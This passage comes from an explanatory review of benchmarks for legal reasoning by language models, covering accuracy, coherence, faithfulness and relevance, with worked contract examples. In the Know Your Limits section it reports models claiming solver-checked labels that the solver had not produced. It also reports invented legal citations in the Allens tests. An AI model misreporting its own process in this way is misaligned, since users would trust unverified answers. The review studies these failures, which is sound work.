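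The multiple-choice questions are harder than usual because each presents two to five legal statements and the options are combinations of them, such as "only i and iv". On questions with 16 options, where guessing would score about 6%, GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.4%. These figures do not show that models handle open questions better, because open answers earn partial credit, while a combination with one wrong statement earns nothing.

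Fan and colleagues also varied the number of options on 385 questions about Swiss law, keeping the five statements in each question the same. Accuracy fell for all seven models they tested.

| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
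| GPT-4.1 | 58.0% | 42.3% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5% | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| o3-mini | 50.0% | 33.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to guessing and to reliance on superficial cues. Random guessing among all the options can explain only part of it. If Gemini had known the answer to 58% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would have scored about 69% with four options and 59% with 32. It actually scored 36% with 32 options.

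Partial knowledge probably explains much of the rest. The 32-option version lists every true-or-false combination of the five statements, so the model has to judge all five correctly. With four options, judging one or two statements correctly may be enough to rule out the other three combinations. If Gemini's five judgements were independent, a score of 36% would correspond to judging about 81% of individual statements correctly. The same legal knowledge could therefore produce a score of 81%, 69% or 36%, depending on the question format.

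The format also affects the ranking. DeepSeek-V3 came third when questions had four options and last when they had 32, although the models in third to fifth place were too close with four options for their order to mean much. All groups of models did worse when a question asked which statements were incorrect, and reasoning models' scores fell the most. The newest models tested date from early 2026, so the scores understate what later ones can do.

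### DeonticBench: applying rules in the prompt

A model can fail a LEXam question because it doesn't know Swiss law or because it can't apply it. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) removes the first cause by putting the relevant rules and facts in the prompt. In its 6,232 tasks, the model must work out, for example, how much federal tax a person owes, what an airline charges for a set of bags, whether a state's housing law permits something, or whether an immigration appeal succeeded.

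The models attempted the tasks in three ways. In the direct condition, they reasoned in ordinary language. In the other two, they translated the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and a separate program worked out the answer. Only one of the Prolog conditions included worked examples. A person can inspect the Prolog code to see how the model interpreted the law, but the code sometimes doesn't run, which counts as a wrong answer.

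Dou and colleagues report scores on small sets of hard cases. No model got more than 45.8% of the hard tax calculations right, even when answers within one dollar counted as correct. On the hard housing questions, which all have yes-or-no answers, the highest macro-F1 was 46.8 out of 100, roughly what random guessing would score. The eight general-purpose models scored 17 to 32 when they answered those questions directly.

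Scores that far below chance result from how the researchers chose the cases. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice on every task using Prolog, collected the tasks on which at least one run failed, and had people remove the unclear ones. The hard sets therefore concentrate the models' known mistakes, along with any errors in the answer key that the reviewers missed. These sets help locate weaknesses but do not show how often a model would be wrong on ordinary housing questions.

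The most useful result is a breakdown of errors in the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. The ranges cover the two Prolog conditions.

| Task | Most common error | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Housing law | Wrong rule | 94–97% |
| Immigration appeals | Wrong rule | 43–77% |
| Tax calculations | Wrong facts, such as a person's filing status | 42–52% |
| Airline fees | Wrong arithmetic | 75–100% |

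In the housing cases, the models were given the statutes but still applied the wrong provision or misread its conditions, so supplying the law evidently does not guarantee that a model will use the right rule. In the tax cases, the models more often had the right rule but misapplied it because they encoded the person's circumstances incorrectly.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on accuracy. Worked examples raised o3's score on airline fees from 18.5% to 90.8%, but lowered its score on tax calculations from 44.4% to 15.2%. The tax set has only 35 cases, so each of its scores could be off by about 15 percentage points, but the airline difference is far too large to be noise. A single accuracy figure for rule application would not show how much the scores vary with the prompt and the task.

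### GPT-4's help in law exams

An early experiment also found that results depended on the question format. Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, compared law students' exam results with and without help from GPT-4, then the strongest model available. GPT-4 improved their answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions. According to JD Journal's *AI's Impact on Law Students' Exam Performance* (2023), the 48 students came from an introductory course on American law and a course on insurance law, and their multiple-choice results rose by 29 percentage points. Weak students gained 45 points, while strong students' scores fell by about 20.

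One explanation is that multiple-choice scores mainly reflect knowledge of rules, while essay scores depend more on applying them. A multiple-choice question identifies the issue and lists the right answer among the options, so a student who learns the rule from GPT-4 can often pick it out. An essay question requires the student to find the issues in the facts and apply the rules to those facts. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cite earlier research in which GPT-3.5's exam answers explained basic rules well but often missed issues and applied the rules superficially.

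The experiment does not prove this, because the students may have used GPT-4 badly. When Choi and Schwarcz had GPT-4 write exams alone, it performed like a mediocre student with basic prompts, but with the best prompts it outperformed the average student, with or without AI help. Schwarcz suggested that strong students stopped looking for issues themselves once the model had framed the question. The gains and losses may also be partly due to regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked students by their first exam, some of the weakest would have improved and some of the strongest would have slipped on a second exam even without AI.

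Choi and colleagues followed up with a randomised trial in which 60 law students drafted a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. Using GPT-4 changed the average grade on each task by between −0.07 and +0.24 points on a 4-point scale, but cut the time taken by 12 to 32%.

Later trials found larger benefits for written work. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, report that the reasoning model o1-preview deepened participants' analysis. In another trial, with about 100 students, AI help improved summaries of legal sources by 50 to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. But some of the stronger drafts got worse when the students later used AI to revise their memos. The 2023 result is therefore evidence about how students used GPT-4 at the time, not about a lasting limit on AI help with essays.

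### Does a legal question have one right answer?

Grading with an answer key assumes that each question has a right answer and that whoever wrote the key knows it. In DeonticBench's immigration cases, the key uses the appeals office's decision as the right answer. It also counts a case as accepted if the office sent it back for a new decision, although the applicant may still lose. LEXam's judge compares open answers with one professor's solution, so a sound argument for a different result may lose points.

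Legal philosophers disagree about whether every legal question has a right answer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart argued that legal rules have a core of clear cases and a margin of unclear ones, in which judges have to choose. Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases generally have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. The dispute matters less for writing a test than it seems, because even if Dworkin was right, competent lawyers disagree about the right answer in a hard case, and there is nowhere to look it up.

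As Nagl explains, German law deals with the problem by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. The rule applies to exams that control access to a profession, because the German constitution protects the freedom to choose an occupation. Courts can fully review whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer as wrong, but they leave most judgements about persuasiveness and structure to the examiner.

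The rule protects a defensible conclusion, but an answer with weak arguments can still earn fewer points than one with strong arguments. A related rule forbids counting the same error twice. An examiner following the German rules would deduct points for the false rule in Answer C, but could not deduct more for the conclusion merely because it follows from that rule.

Automatic graders may not apply either rule. Nagl searched for studies up to October 2026 and found none that had tested a grader with defensible alternative solutions or follow-on errors. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that such tests matter, because the model judges they examined differed most from the human experts on the answers the experts themselves disagreed about.

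Some questions about contract formation do have right answers, though. Answers B and C contradict rules that courts settled long ago, and even a consistent argument would not make them defensible under traditional common law. Many formation questions depend only on rules like these, so a fixed answer key works well for them.

In Ana and Ben's case, it is arguable whether Ben's question about instalments was a counter-offer. One possible answer is that it was, because Ana could reasonably have read the wording of his letter as a refusal to pay all at once. On that view, her offer ended on 3 March, and Ben's letter of 6 March was a new offer that she never accepted. This is probably the weaker view, but an examiner might well find it defensible, even though it would be wrong under a key that allows only "contract".

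A test author can avoid the difficulty by changing the facts, for example by having Ben write that he is only asking and has not decided anything. The question would then have one right answer, but it would no longer test whether a model can interpret an ambiguous letter.

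## Coherence: whether the reasons support the conclusion

When lawyers could defend more than one conclusion, a grader has to judge how well an answer's reasons support the conclusion it reaches. Researchers usually call this coherence, but they also use the word for smooth writing, the absence of contradictions, and agreement with the law as a whole. An answer can have some of these qualities while lacking others.

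### Four meanings of coherence

- Readability means that the text reads smoothly, with clear sentences in a sensible order.
- Consistency means that no two statements in the answer contradict each other. Whether repeated answers agree is a matter of reliability.
- Support means that the conclusion follows from the stated reasons.
- Fit means that the answer agrees with the principles behind the wider body of law.

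The reasoning in a single answer is coherent if it is consistent and supports the conclusion. An answer is inconsistent if it has Ana's offer ending on 3 March and Ben accepting it on 6 March. An answer that goes straight from "a revocation takes effect on arrival" to "so they made a contract on 6 March" is consistent but lacks support, because it leaves out how Ben accepted.

Reasons in law usually support a conclusion less strongly than a mathematical proof does, because new facts can defeat a good legal argument but not a valid proof. For example, "Ben accepted an open offer, so there is a contract" is no longer a good argument if Ben is six years old. A legal argument therefore has to deal with any exceptions the facts raise.

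In *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978), the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick called rules consistent if they do not conflict, but coherent only if they also make sense together because they serve common principles or values. Ronald Dworkin went further in *Law's Empire* (1986), arguing that judges should read the law as if a single author had written it and choose the interpretation that fits past decisions and gives them the best moral justification.

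The rules on posted letters show the difference between consistency and coherence. An acceptance takes effect when it is posted, but a revocation takes effect only when it arrives. These rules are consistent, but on their own they look arbitrary. The judge in *Byrne* reasoned that if a revocation took effect on posting, people who had accepted by post could not rely on their contract until they were sure that no revocation was already on its way. Both rules are coherent because they protect the person who accepts.

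Answer C is readable, consistent and well supported, but still wrong, because it starts from a false rule.

How far an accurate answer can be incoherent depends on what accuracy covers. If only the conclusion has to be right, the reasons can be completely muddled. If every statement has to be true, the answer can't contradict itself, but its reasons can still fail to support its conclusion. Answer D has this fault because it leaves out the revocation. A grader could also call that omission an error of application, so accuracy and coherence overlap here.

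### Readable text

Li and Wu's benchmark, LegalEval-Q, mainly measures readability. It uses an automatic scorer trained on answers to Chinese legal questions. One language model writes a critique of an answer's content, structure and language, and gives an overall verdict. A second model takes the answer, the critique and the verdict and outputs a score out of 100.

Li and Wu used the scorer to grade 49 models on 60 questions. A 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 came first with an average of 94.1, while ChatGPT-4o averaged 74.6. Scores levelled off at about 14 billion parameters, and longer answers did not score higher than shorter ones.

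The single score doesn't show how much of a model's lead comes from coherence, because the critique also covers relevance and professional accuracy. Some training examples paired a question with the answer to a different one so that the scorer would learn to penalise irrelevance. DeepSeek-V3's first place is also less impressive because its answers were among those used to train the scorer, and they had the highest average score in the training data too.

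Readability is in any case a poor guide to support, as Kang and colleagues' first test of ChatGPT showed.

### Contradictions planted in contracts

In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice contradictions. They used a language model to plant flaws in real contracts from two public collections, CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Five of the ten categories of flaw test consistency, using conflicts within the contract such as two clauses with incompatible obligations. The other five concern conflicts with legislation. These are closer to testing fit, although a clause that breaks a statute is a simpler problem than one that violates a legal principle.

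In the simplest task, four models had to determine whether a contract contained any discrepancy. The table gives their results for direct contradictions within CUAD contracts. The rates for unaltered contracts are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81% | about 74% | 53.4% |
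| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | about 95% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69% | about 88% | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | about 83% | 34.5% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that models often miss subtle errors, but false alarms were the bigger problem in their results. Real contracts have ambiguities and gaps of their own, which may explain some of the false alarms. Three of the models flagged the originals more often than the altered versions, which is harder to explain. The prompts contained both versions of a contract, so the models may have mixed up which one to judge.

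These are also older models, and the task was to find contradictions in somebody else's document. A model could do badly at this and still write consistent answers.

### Correct decisions with missing reasons

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures whether the reasons support the conclusion in decisions that apply written rules to facts. In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. The first relies on a missed deadline, even though a valid waiver had excused the delay. The second accounts for the waiver and rejects the claim for lack of coverage.

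The benchmark covers policies, contracts, administrative rules and transactions between basketball teams. Six open-weight models answered 904 prompts 16 times each. Another language model then extracted the rules, evidence and intermediate judgements from each response, and a program compared them with the grounds the decision required. To count as complete, a response had to use the right rules, judge every condition correctly, back those judgements with evidence, combine them properly and reach the right decision. Three experts reviewed a sample and agreed with the automatic labels 87% of the time.

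| Model | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with complete grounds | Share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |

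On average, 40.2% of the correct decisions had incomplete grounds. The commonest failure was in the use of rules.

This figure probably overstates how often the reasons fail to support the decision. If a claim must meet three conditions and fails one, a lawyer can soundly reject it on that ground alone, but RGDT-Bench requires a judgement on all three. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on how a response combines its judgements, the average fell to 35.7%. However, the remaining checks still required a judgement on every condition, so a response that soundly rejected a claim on one ground alone would still count as a failure.

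When the prompt required every condition, rule and piece of evidence, the share of correct decisions with incomplete grounds fell by only about two percentage points. So the models were not leaving out grounds merely because the prompt hadn't asked for them.

Existing automatic graders rarely detected that an answer was incomplete. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 of them the correct answers and measured how often each one scored a complete answer above an incomplete one. Guessing would do this 50% of the time, and the best grader did it 57% of the time. A model trained specifically for the task reached 69%.

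### Freedom of expression cases

The European Court of Human Rights publishes long explanations of its decisions, so researchers can compare its reasons with a model's. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues collected 30 recent cases on Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The Court examines such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it pursued a legitimate aim and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

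GPT-5.4 received the Court's summary of the facts, wrote an assessment and predicted whether the Court had found a violation. One prompt gave no guidance on method, another contained an expert's description of the four steps, and a third used a method the model had derived from the Court's guide. Three senior law students compared the assessments in 22 of the cases with the Court's reasoning and scored each step for comprehensiveness.

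| Prompt | Steps present | Average comprehensiveness, out of 5 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's method | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Method from the Court's guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always predicting a violation | – | – | 77% |

The expert's method produced the best reasoning but did not improve the predictions, which were hardly better than predicting a violation every time. Across 60 scored assessments, comprehensiveness had almost no correlation with a correct prediction (r = 0.08). The average comprehensiveness score was 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong.

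The study is too small to establish that good reasoning and correct predictions are unrelated. Only about a fifth of the predictions were wrong, and nearly all the scores were high. The students' scores were usually within a point of each other, but the students agreed little better than chance on which assessments deserved higher marks. Scores this noisy could hardly correlate strongly with whether the predictions were correct. They also measure more than whether the reasons support the conclusion, because an assessment loses points when it differs from the Court's.

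*Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner, provides a clearer example of missing support. Using the expert's method, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. An unlawful interference is enough for a violation, so the model should have either found a violation on that ground or explained why the interference was lawful. It went on to the next step without doing either.

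The Court accepted that the interference was lawful, partly because the parties did not dispute this. GPT-5.4 did not have that information, so its view of the law is excusable. But it also failed to draw the conclusion that followed from that view, and a grader could find this fault without knowing how the Court had decided.

### Strict logic and unstated assumptions

The strictest test of support is whether the reasons prove the conclusion. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, applied it to ContractNLI, which pairs text from real non-disclosure agreements with statements about them. If P is the text and H the statement, their definitions are:

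- P entails H if "P and not H" is impossible.
- P contradicts H if "P and H" is impossible.
- In every other case the label is neutral.

Relabelling the data under these definitions changed 109 labels, 71 of them from entailment to neutral. One clause, for example, allows the recipient to use confidential information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The agreement may not state that purpose, so it doesn't strictly follow that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement, though a lawyer might well draw that conclusion. Even under these definitions, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, mostly because they differed over whether a statement needed an extra assumption.

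Wang and colleagues compared several ways of answering, three of which appear below. In the direct condition, the model just chose a label. In the other two, it first translated the text and the statement into formal logic. Then either the model or Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas can all be true together, worked out the label from those formulas.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over the formulas | Z3 checks the formulas |
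|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always choosing the most common label would score 48%. Wang and colleagues report that formal structure improves accuracy, but reasoning over formulas beat answering directly for only three of the five models.

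Z3 scored lower even though its conclusions always follow from the formulas. The translations were often incomplete or contained assumptions the model had made up, and a valid inference from a bad translation can give the wrong label. In addition, 29% of Llama's programs and 24% of DeepSeek's were still unusable after three attempts to fix them. All of Claude's programs eventually ran, so its results give the cleanest comparison. Claude's own reading of the formulas gave the right label more often than Z3 did.

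The models achieved that higher accuracy but misreported how they reached their answers. The prompt asked them to classify each pair by running the solver. They often answered "entailment" or "contradiction" as if they had done so, although Z3 returned "neutral" when the researchers ran the code. The rate of such answers ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable code. A user could therefore trust a label in the false belief that a solver had checked it.

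### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. Lawyers have long asked whether judges' explanations are faithful in this sense. In 1929 the American judge Joseph Hutcheson described reaching decisions by a hunch and then looking for reasons to justify them. A judgment written that way can be perfectly coherent without being faithful.

A reader cannot tell from one answer whether it is faithful. A model might choose "contract" because most exam problems about posted acceptances end that way, and then write the same Answer A it would have written after working through the rules. Faithfulness is harder to judge in closed models because they may hide part of their reasoning. In the human rights study, GPT-5.4 averaged 1,709 to 3,550 tokens (words or word fragments) of hidden reasoning, depending on the prompt, and only 963 to 1,341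 for the assessment that the students read.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested faithfulness by tampering with models' reasoning. Its legal section has 1,082 multiple-choice questions. Twelve open-weight reasoning models first answered normally. The researchers then inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. In Ana and Ben's case, such an argument might begin by claiming that a revocation takes effect on posting.

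A model counts as faithful on a question if it meets three conditions:

- In the normal run, its reasoning and its answer favour the same option, or it explains why it changed its mind.
- The same is true of the run with the inserted argument.
- The inserted argument changes the option favoured by the model's own reasoning or by its final answer.

A model that accepted the false rule about revocations and concluded that there was no contract would pass because its answer would depend on its stated reasons, although the answer would be wrong, like Answer C. A model that accepted the rule and then answered "contract" without explanation would fail.

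On the legal questions, the models met all three conditions 70.2% of the time on average. Scores ranged from 39.6% for gpt-oss-120B to 91.0% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Larger models did not consistently score higher. The larger Qwen3 model scored far higher than the smaller one, but the larger gpt-oss model scored lower than the smaller one. The averages exclude about a quarter of the questions, mainly because the test only works when the inserted argument opposes the model's original position.

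Under the third condition, a model fails if it openly identifies the inserted mistake and returns to its original answer, although a lawyer would call that good reasoning. A low score can therefore reflect resistance to bad arguments as well as unfaithfulness. Han and colleagues found that this condition caused fewer failures than unexplained changes of position, but that finding covers all their subjects, not only law.

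RFEval also examines only the model's written output. If changing the written reasons changes the answer, the reasons have some influence on it, but they may still omit other influences, such as a bias toward the most common outcome.

### Eliza Mik's argument

Some critics deny that language models reason about law at all, however coherent their answers look. Mik (2026), in *Contractual Deepfakes*, makes the case with regard to drafting contracts. The argument has five main premises:

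1. A language model produces text by calculating which word is likely to come next, using patterns from its training text.
2. These patterns connect words with other words. Understanding a word requires connecting it with things in the world, which text alone cannot teach.
3. The words of a contract get their meaning from a particular transaction and what the parties knew about it, whereas the model learned its patterns earlier, from other texts.
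4. A model can therefore repeat a legal rule without being able to apply it. British law requires the terms of consumer contracts to be fair, and knowing which words tend to appear near "fair" does not reveal whether a given term is fair.
5. Drafting a suitable contract means applying the law to the facts of the transaction and anticipating what might go wrong.

Mik concludes that a model can imitate a contract, and may produce an enforceable one, but cannot be expected to produce one that suits the parties' deal. More legal training data, better prompts and access to legal sources would not help much, because the model would still not understand any of the text.

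Mik supports the second premise with a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an underwater cable between two castaways and learns to imitate their messages. It can keep up small talk but fails when one of them asks for help with a real problem. Mik adds that the octopus could not draft a sensible contract for the sale of coconuts, because it would not know that coconuts rot.

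The experiments weaken the fourth premise most. Qwen3.5 27B reached the right decision with complete grounds in two thirds of its responses on RGDT-Bench. Recombining common phrases might produce a correct yes or no, but it is unlikely to select the right rule, judge each condition and cite the evidence for it. The models may have seen some of the source documents in training, so memory could explain part of this result, but it can't easily explain the results of RFEval, where a newly written argument usually changed a model's reasoning or answer in a coherent way. A model produces its output by predicting the next word, but that alone doesn't determine whether the calculation behind the prediction can apply a rule. The evidence Mik cites for weak reasoning dates from 2025 or earlier.

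Other results fit Mik's view better. GPT-5.4 reproduced the Court's four steps almost perfectly but predicted the outcomes no better than a fixed guess. In *Tergek*, it also missed that prison staff cannot reasonably check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages, a practical point that helped decide the case. Mik expects models to lack this kind of real-world knowledge, though one case is weak evidence.

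The second premise, that understanding requires a body, is harder to test. If it is true by definition, no exam result could refute it, but it also would not predict which legal problems a model will get wrong.

None of these experiments tested drafting, where Mik's argument is strongest. Each prompt supplied the facts that mattered, whereas a lawyer drafting a contract has to find out what the client has not thought to mention. A model could also ask the client questions, but testing that ability would require a client to answer them.

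## Relevance: the issues, facts and authorities that matter

A lawyer must know which facts could change the advice in order to ask a client useful questions. Writing an answer takes the same judgement, because the writer has to choose what to include. If the writer chooses badly, the answer may discuss the wrong legal issue, overlook the decisive fact, rely on another country's statute, or fail to tell a tenant whom to call.

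### Four levels of relevance

| Level | What a grader checks | In Ana and Ben's dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | The answer deals with the legal questions the facts raise | Whether the revocation came too late, and not whether $5,000 is a fair price |
| Facts | It uses the facts that affect the result | The dates on which the letters were posted and arrived |
| Authorities | The rules it cites apply at that place and date | *Byrne*, and not section 145 of the German Civil Code |
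| Help | It gives this user what they need | A student needs the analysis, while Ben needs to know what to do if Ana won't paint |

One way to find the relevant facts is to change each fact in turn and see whether the result changes. Ana and Ben would still have a contract if the price were $6,000, but not if Ben had posted his acceptance on 8 March. This method misses some relevant facts, such as Ben's question about instalments. Deleting it leaves the result unchanged, but a good answer discusses the question because it might have ended the offer.

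Most of the true statements in Answer D are irrelevant. Such padding makes an answer less relevant but not less complete, because completeness falls only when an answer omits something that matters. Relevance also differs from brevity, which depends only on length. Cutting Answer D to its last two sentences would make it brief, but it would still omit the revocation. Adding all of Answer A would make it complete, but readers would have to search for the part that decides the case, a flaw that graders who like long answers may overlook.

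### Counting the points an answer covers

The usual way to measure relevance is to have an expert list the points a good answer should make and then compute the share that the model's answer covers. Zheng and colleagues' "content relevance" works this way. Vals AI, a company that tests models, has lawyers write a similar list for each question in its legal research benchmark, including only items that a correct answer needs.

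Suppose an expert lists four points for Ana and Ben's dispute.

| Point | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's question left the offer open | Right | Right | Missing | Missing |
| Ana could withdraw despite her promise | Right | Wrong | Right | Missing |
| Her revocation took effect only on arrival | Right | Missing | Wrong | Missing |
| Ben's acceptance took effect on posting | Right | Right | Missing | Right |
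| Points right | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Points raised, right or wrong | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If only correct points count, C and D tie, even though C deals with Ana's attempt to withdraw and D ignores it. Counting every point raised, right or wrong, puts C ahead. A coverage score therefore mixes accuracy with relevance unless the grader records them separately. It also depends on the expert's list, since a sound point that the expert didn't think of gets no credit.

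### Answer relevancy and the Indian retrieval study

A cheaper measure, called answer relevancy, needs no expert. It comes from RAGAS, a set of automatic measures that Shahul Es and others published for systems that search documents before answering. The idea is that if an answer is on topic, a reader should be able to guess the question from it. The calculation has three steps:

1. A language model reads the answer and writes N questions that it could be answering.
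2. Another model turns the user's question and each generated question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text.
3. A program measures how similar the user's question is to each generated question and takes the average.

As a formula:

answer relevancy = (1/N) × [cos(q, g₁) + cos(q, g₂) + … + cos(q, g_N)]

Here q is the embedding of the user's question and g₁ to g_N are the embeddings of the generated questions. The cosine, cos(q, g) = (q · g) / (‖q‖ × ‖g‖), is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Three generated questions with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 give a score of 0.90.

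Nothing in the formula depends on the law. From Answer A or Answer C, a model would probably guess that the question was whether Ana and Ben have a contract, so both should score well even though C is wrong. Answer D might score lower, because some of the guessed questions would be about the general requirements for a contract. The measure can therefore detect an off-topic answer, but not legal errors in an answer that stays on topic.

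Kanishkavardhan, Gowtham and Maheswari (2026), in *A retrieval-augmented multi-stage prompting framework for legal analysis*, used answer relevancy to test a search system for Indian law. The system finds passages in court judgments and other legal texts and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer in IRAC order. Three models answered 50 queries about finding cases, interpreting statutes and explaining legal issues.

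| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer relevancy | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of claims supported by the retrieved text | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.769 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.131 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| Similarity in meaning to the reference answer | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.029 |

Kanishkavardhan and colleagues conclude that Llama gives accurate answers that match what users want to know. The relevancy score cannot support the claim about accuracy. The second row cannot support it either, because a judgment can still support a claim after a later court has overruled it.

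The last row, also a cosine, is the strangest. A value of 0.03 would normally mean that the answers were almost unrelated to the reference answers, yet Kanishkavardhan and colleagues take it as a sign that all three models conveyed the right meaning. Even a wrong answer to a legal question usually shares a topic with the right one, so a calculation error seems more likely. BLEU and ROUGE-L also conflict, since a BLEU score of about 0.75 implies near-copies of the reference answers, while a ROUGE-L score of about 0.13 implies little shared wording.

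The study's relevancy scores do not show whether the answers were mostly right or mostly wrong. Lawyers could have determined this by reading the 50 sets of answers, but the study leaves expert grading to future work.

### Missing facts and distracting facts

Most legal benchmarks supply facts that someone has already selected, which clients don't do. *Fact construction as a missing layer in legal AI* (Shao, Yu and Huang, 2026) quotes legal-aid standards warning that clients may not see why some facts matter and may overrate others. Ben, for example, might talk at length about his paintwork and never mention when he posted his letter.

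Shao and colleagues simulated such interviews using 100 anonymised records from a legal clinic. One model played the client and revealed facts only when asked. A second asked the questions, a third wrote up the facts, and a fourth compared the result with the clinic's record. The write-ups were usable when the case was consistent and involved a single dispute. They were worse when a case had several episodes, many figures or second-hand reports, or when anonymisation made it unclear who was who. The models used as graders agreed only moderately with each other, so the scores are approximate.

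Another benchmark, SG-LegalClarify, tests whether models recognise that a legal problem is ambiguous. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* that applying law to someone's circumstances means knowing which facts matter and when to ask for more before reaching a conclusion. The company Scale AI and a Singapore government agency used the benchmark to evaluate 19 models on 1,860 scenarios in ten areas of Singapore law.

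Researchers can also add a fact that should make no difference and see whether the answer changes. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran ran a similar test in *Judge AI* (2025), giving GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 American federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, which had no bearing on the legal question, and some made the lower court's decision conflict with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on how sympathetic the defendant was, which did affect the judges' decisions.

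Sympathy is probably easy for a model to ignore, because it looks unlike a legal reason. A harder test would add a fact that resembles a relevant one. Suppose Ana told a neighbour on 4 March that she had changed her mind. This has no effect on the contract if the neighbour kept quiet. But if the neighbour told Ben before he posted his acceptance, the offer may have ended, because in *Dickinson* the buyer learned from a third party that the seller no longer meant to sell to him. A model that only matches facts to familiar cases could easily confuse the two versions.

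### The law of the right place

Some of the clearest examples of irrelevant authorities come from Australia. In 2024, the law firm Allens launched a benchmark of how well chatbots answer questions about Australian law. For the 2025 round, 23 of its senior lawyers graded answers to 30 questions in ten practice areas against the standard of an Australian lawyer with five years' experience (Allens, 2025). They tested six models, including GPT-4o with and without web search, and asked each model every question three times.

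Each answer could earn ten marks:

- Substance was worth five marks. Full marks required an accurate answer that covered all material issues.
- Citations were worth three. A single invented source reduced this mark to zero.
- Clarity was worth two.

On the same questions, the average substance mark rose from 1.92 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025, when the tests included newer models. Citations improved less. Allens published two conflicting sets of average citation marks, but in both the best model averaged only about 1.6 out of 3. The underlying case or statute was missing or invented in 23% of answers. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 had the most high-quality answers, averaging above eight out of ten on 6 of the 30 questions.

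Allens uses the term "cross-jurisdiction infection" for models bringing in law from larger countries. One question asked how an Australian court would interpret a patent claim in light of new gene-editing technology. Nearly all the answers mentioned the doctrine of equivalents, which Allens says is part of patent law in places such as the United States and Britain but not Australia. In one answer, GPT-4o correctly noted that the doctrine is not Australian law but still brought it in by claiming that a Canadian case had influenced the Australian courts. Other answers cited invented Australian cases that supposedly applied it.

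Web search did not reliably help. For a contract question set in Parramatta, near Sydney, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a Canadian legal guide written by volunteers, plus an English case from 1962. The English case might be defensible, since Australian courts can treat English decisions as persuasive, but the Canadian guide is a poor main source. The marking scheme doesn't score jurisdiction separately, so the results don't show how often models relied on sources from the wrong jurisdiction. All these models are also now old.

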